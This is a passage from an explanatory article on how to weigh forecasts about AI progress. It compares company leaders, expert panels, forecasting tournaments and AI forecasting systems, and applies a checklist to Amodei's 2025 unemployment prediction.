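After both corrections, changing the weights moves the answer by only about three percentage points instead of ten. The answer now depends more on the corrections, especially the panel's, because the panel has the most weight. If events happen three times as fast as the panel expects, instead of twice as fast, the weighted answer rises from 39% to 46%.

The evidence for both corrections comes from the same 18 months of fast progress. If progress slows, the panel's original forecast could be right and the leader's even further off. On a question about employment, where the panel's forecasts haven't been too slow so far, it makes more sense to correct only the leader's forecast, which gives 30% with the unequal weights. If the leader's low weight of 0.2 was partly a response to early dates, it should go up once the dates have been corrected, because otherwise the same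 error counts against the leader twice.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run trust

Ideally, a reader could use the accuracy of people's forecasts about next year to decide whom to believe about 2050 or 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 tournament. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions that had resolved, then compared the groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction and other disasters by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

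This shows that accurate short-run forecasters don't agree on a long-run answer that differs from everyone else's. Some of them expect disaster and some don't. They may still be better at long-run forecasting, but nobody will know for decades. If the most and least accurate participants gave about the same range of estimates, weighting them by short-run accuracy would hardly change the combined estimate.

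The test was also weak. With only 38 questions resolved, chance affected everyone's score enough to hide a modest correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about the long run. Until then, the long-run forecasts of someone with an excellent short-run record deserve only a little extra weight.

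### Reasons to listen to prominent people anyway

An argument can be useful even if the person making it forecasts badly. If a company leader explains why training costs will fall, readers can check the reasoning without trusting the leader. Prominent people's arguments also get more criticism than most, so readers can usually find someone who has looked for mistakes in them.

Leaders may also know things that outsiders can't easily measure. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in capabilities is how fast AI takes over AI research. They say the companies are best placed to track this, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. If a leader published those figures, they would be much better evidence than another predicted date for AGI.

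A forecast can also be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose preparing for an event costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion in losses if the event happened. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. The leader's 80%, the panel's 20% and every combined forecast in the example are above that, so the official doesn't need to decide whom to believe. If preparing cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and the decision would depend on how the official weighted the two forecasts.

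Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about planning. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack even if they consider these events unlikely. Some credible forecasters, including company leaders, expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues don't endorse those dates, but they treat the forecasts as a reason to prepare urgently.

However, this reasoning could justify preparing for almost anything a famous person mentions. The reasoning works only if the disaster's probability is well above zero and preparing would help. Cost also matters, since money spent on one unlikely disaster can't go toward preventing another. A company leader's warning may be the reason an official considers a scenario, but it isn't enough to establish how probable that scenario is.

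The case against trusting prominent people rests mostly on their incentives. Company leaders benefit if investors believe them and lose little if their forecasts are wrong. Metaculus complains in *Less Noise, More Truth* that people who make bold claims go viral but are rarely held accountable. Metaculus competes with these people for attention, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the records of Musk and Ed Zitron suggest it is right about accountability.

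Averaging sources can also count the same opinion twice. Some members of the expert panel raised their forecasts for mathematics because of what Hassabis had said, so averaging the panel with Hassabis gives him more weight than intended. A leader's mistake could spread to the panel's forecasts in the same way.

### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasts from AI systems are now another source to weigh. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models, and uses another model to combine them.

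On questions from forecasting websites and markets, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. ForecastBench supplies the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and it acknowledges that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare those answers with newer systems' forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

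*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a direct contest between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind the professionals, so choosing the best bots before averaging their forecasts mattered a great deal.

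de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has since changed his mind. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of these systems.)

AI progress itself seems to be an exception. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems that year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.90. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters will see one in 20 of their 5% events happen, but Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

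An AI system that makes forecasts is a good source on elections or economic statistics, but it isn't an independent check on forecasts of AI progress, because it probably relies on much of the same published evidence as human forecasters and may repeat their mistakes.

Alexander describes another weakness that matters to governments, which often want to know what would happen if they passed a law. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Even a correct answer may not show what the law would cause. Countries might regulate AI after an accident, for example, and the accident could slow investment whether or not they regulated. The institute is studying this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

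### Tracking people who never volunteered

Hardly any company leaders enter forecasting tournaments, so a record of their accuracy has to come from predictions they make elsewhere. In *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions by well-known people. The AI Prophecy Index does the same for predictions about AI on a much smaller scale, with 22 by Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 by Ajeya Cotra.

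The Prediction Archive ranks people by a cautious estimate of their accuracy called the Wilson score. If it uses the usual 95% level, someone with 9 correct predictions out of 10 scores 60%, while someone with 80 out of 100 scores 71%. This prevents people from reaching the top with a few lucky predictions, but it doesn't account for how hard the predictions were.

Tabarrok was surprised to be ranked the best individual forecaster in the world. He advises readers not to take the numbers too seriously, partly because some statements the AI counts as predictions seem to be about current events. He also expects his rank to fall as the archive grows.

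A better tracker would keep the speaker's original words beside each grade and let the speaker dispute the interpretation before the result is known. It would also record the forecast from a panel or forecasting website for the same event on the same day. Journalists could get that comparison most simply by asking company leaders the questions that the expert panel has already answered. If a leader declined to give a probability, journalists could report the refusal.

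Tracking could also create new problems. People may make safe predictions to build a good record, then use their reputation to promote a bad prediction when it matters most. Readers may rely so much on the rankings that they stop looking at the arguments.

### What governments consult

The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999 and publishes their answers so that anyone can score them. The expert panel on AI is similar but started only in 2025.

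The Forecasting Research Institute has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and US agencies. Much of this work is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much weight officials give the institute's forecasts compared with what company leaders tell them in meetings.

In a RAND report for American policymakers, Sarma and colleagues say governments have historically made too little use of forecasts. One reason is that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that chance. The researchers recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies, and keeping forecasting institutions independent of the companies whose future they predict.

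They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make a government revise its plans, such as AI completing without help software projects that take several weeks, or carrying out more than half of AI research. Officials can then disagree about the date of AGI and still agree on what they will do if the evidence changes.

### Checks for a single forecast

Readers usually see a single forecast, without a panel's answer to compare it with. The first check is whether the forecast could be proved wrong. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Grading that prediction requires deciding how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The table applies this check and others to Amodei's May 2025 statement that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years.

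| Check | Amodei's unemployment forecast |
|---|---|
| Are the outcome and date clear? | Yes. Official statistics will show the rate by mid-2030. |
| Is there a probability? | No. "Could" might mean 5% or 60%. |
| How often has this happened before? | Since monthly records began in 1948, US unemployment has been above 10% only in 1982–83 and 2020. |
| Is it about what AI can do or how people will use it? | Mostly use, because employers decide whether to cut jobs. |
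| Can the speaker see or control the outcome? | Only a small part of it. He knows Anthropic's models but not most employers' plans. |
| Does the speaker gain if people believe it? | Possibly. It makes Anthropic's products sound powerful, though it could also lead to regulation. |
| How have the speaker's similar forecasts turned out? | He has no settled forecasts about national employment. His forecast about code was too early. |
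| What do others say about a similar question? | The expert panel's median was 2% growth in white-collar jobs from 2025 to 2030. |
| Would a different probability change the decision? | Probably not for a cheap step such as improving unemployment statistics, but it would for an expensive new benefit. |

For this forecast, the base rate and the panel are better starting points than Amodei's statement. His knowledge of unreleased models is a reason to raise the probability somewhat. How far to raise it depends on how quickly employers replace people once AI can do their work, and he has no special information about that.
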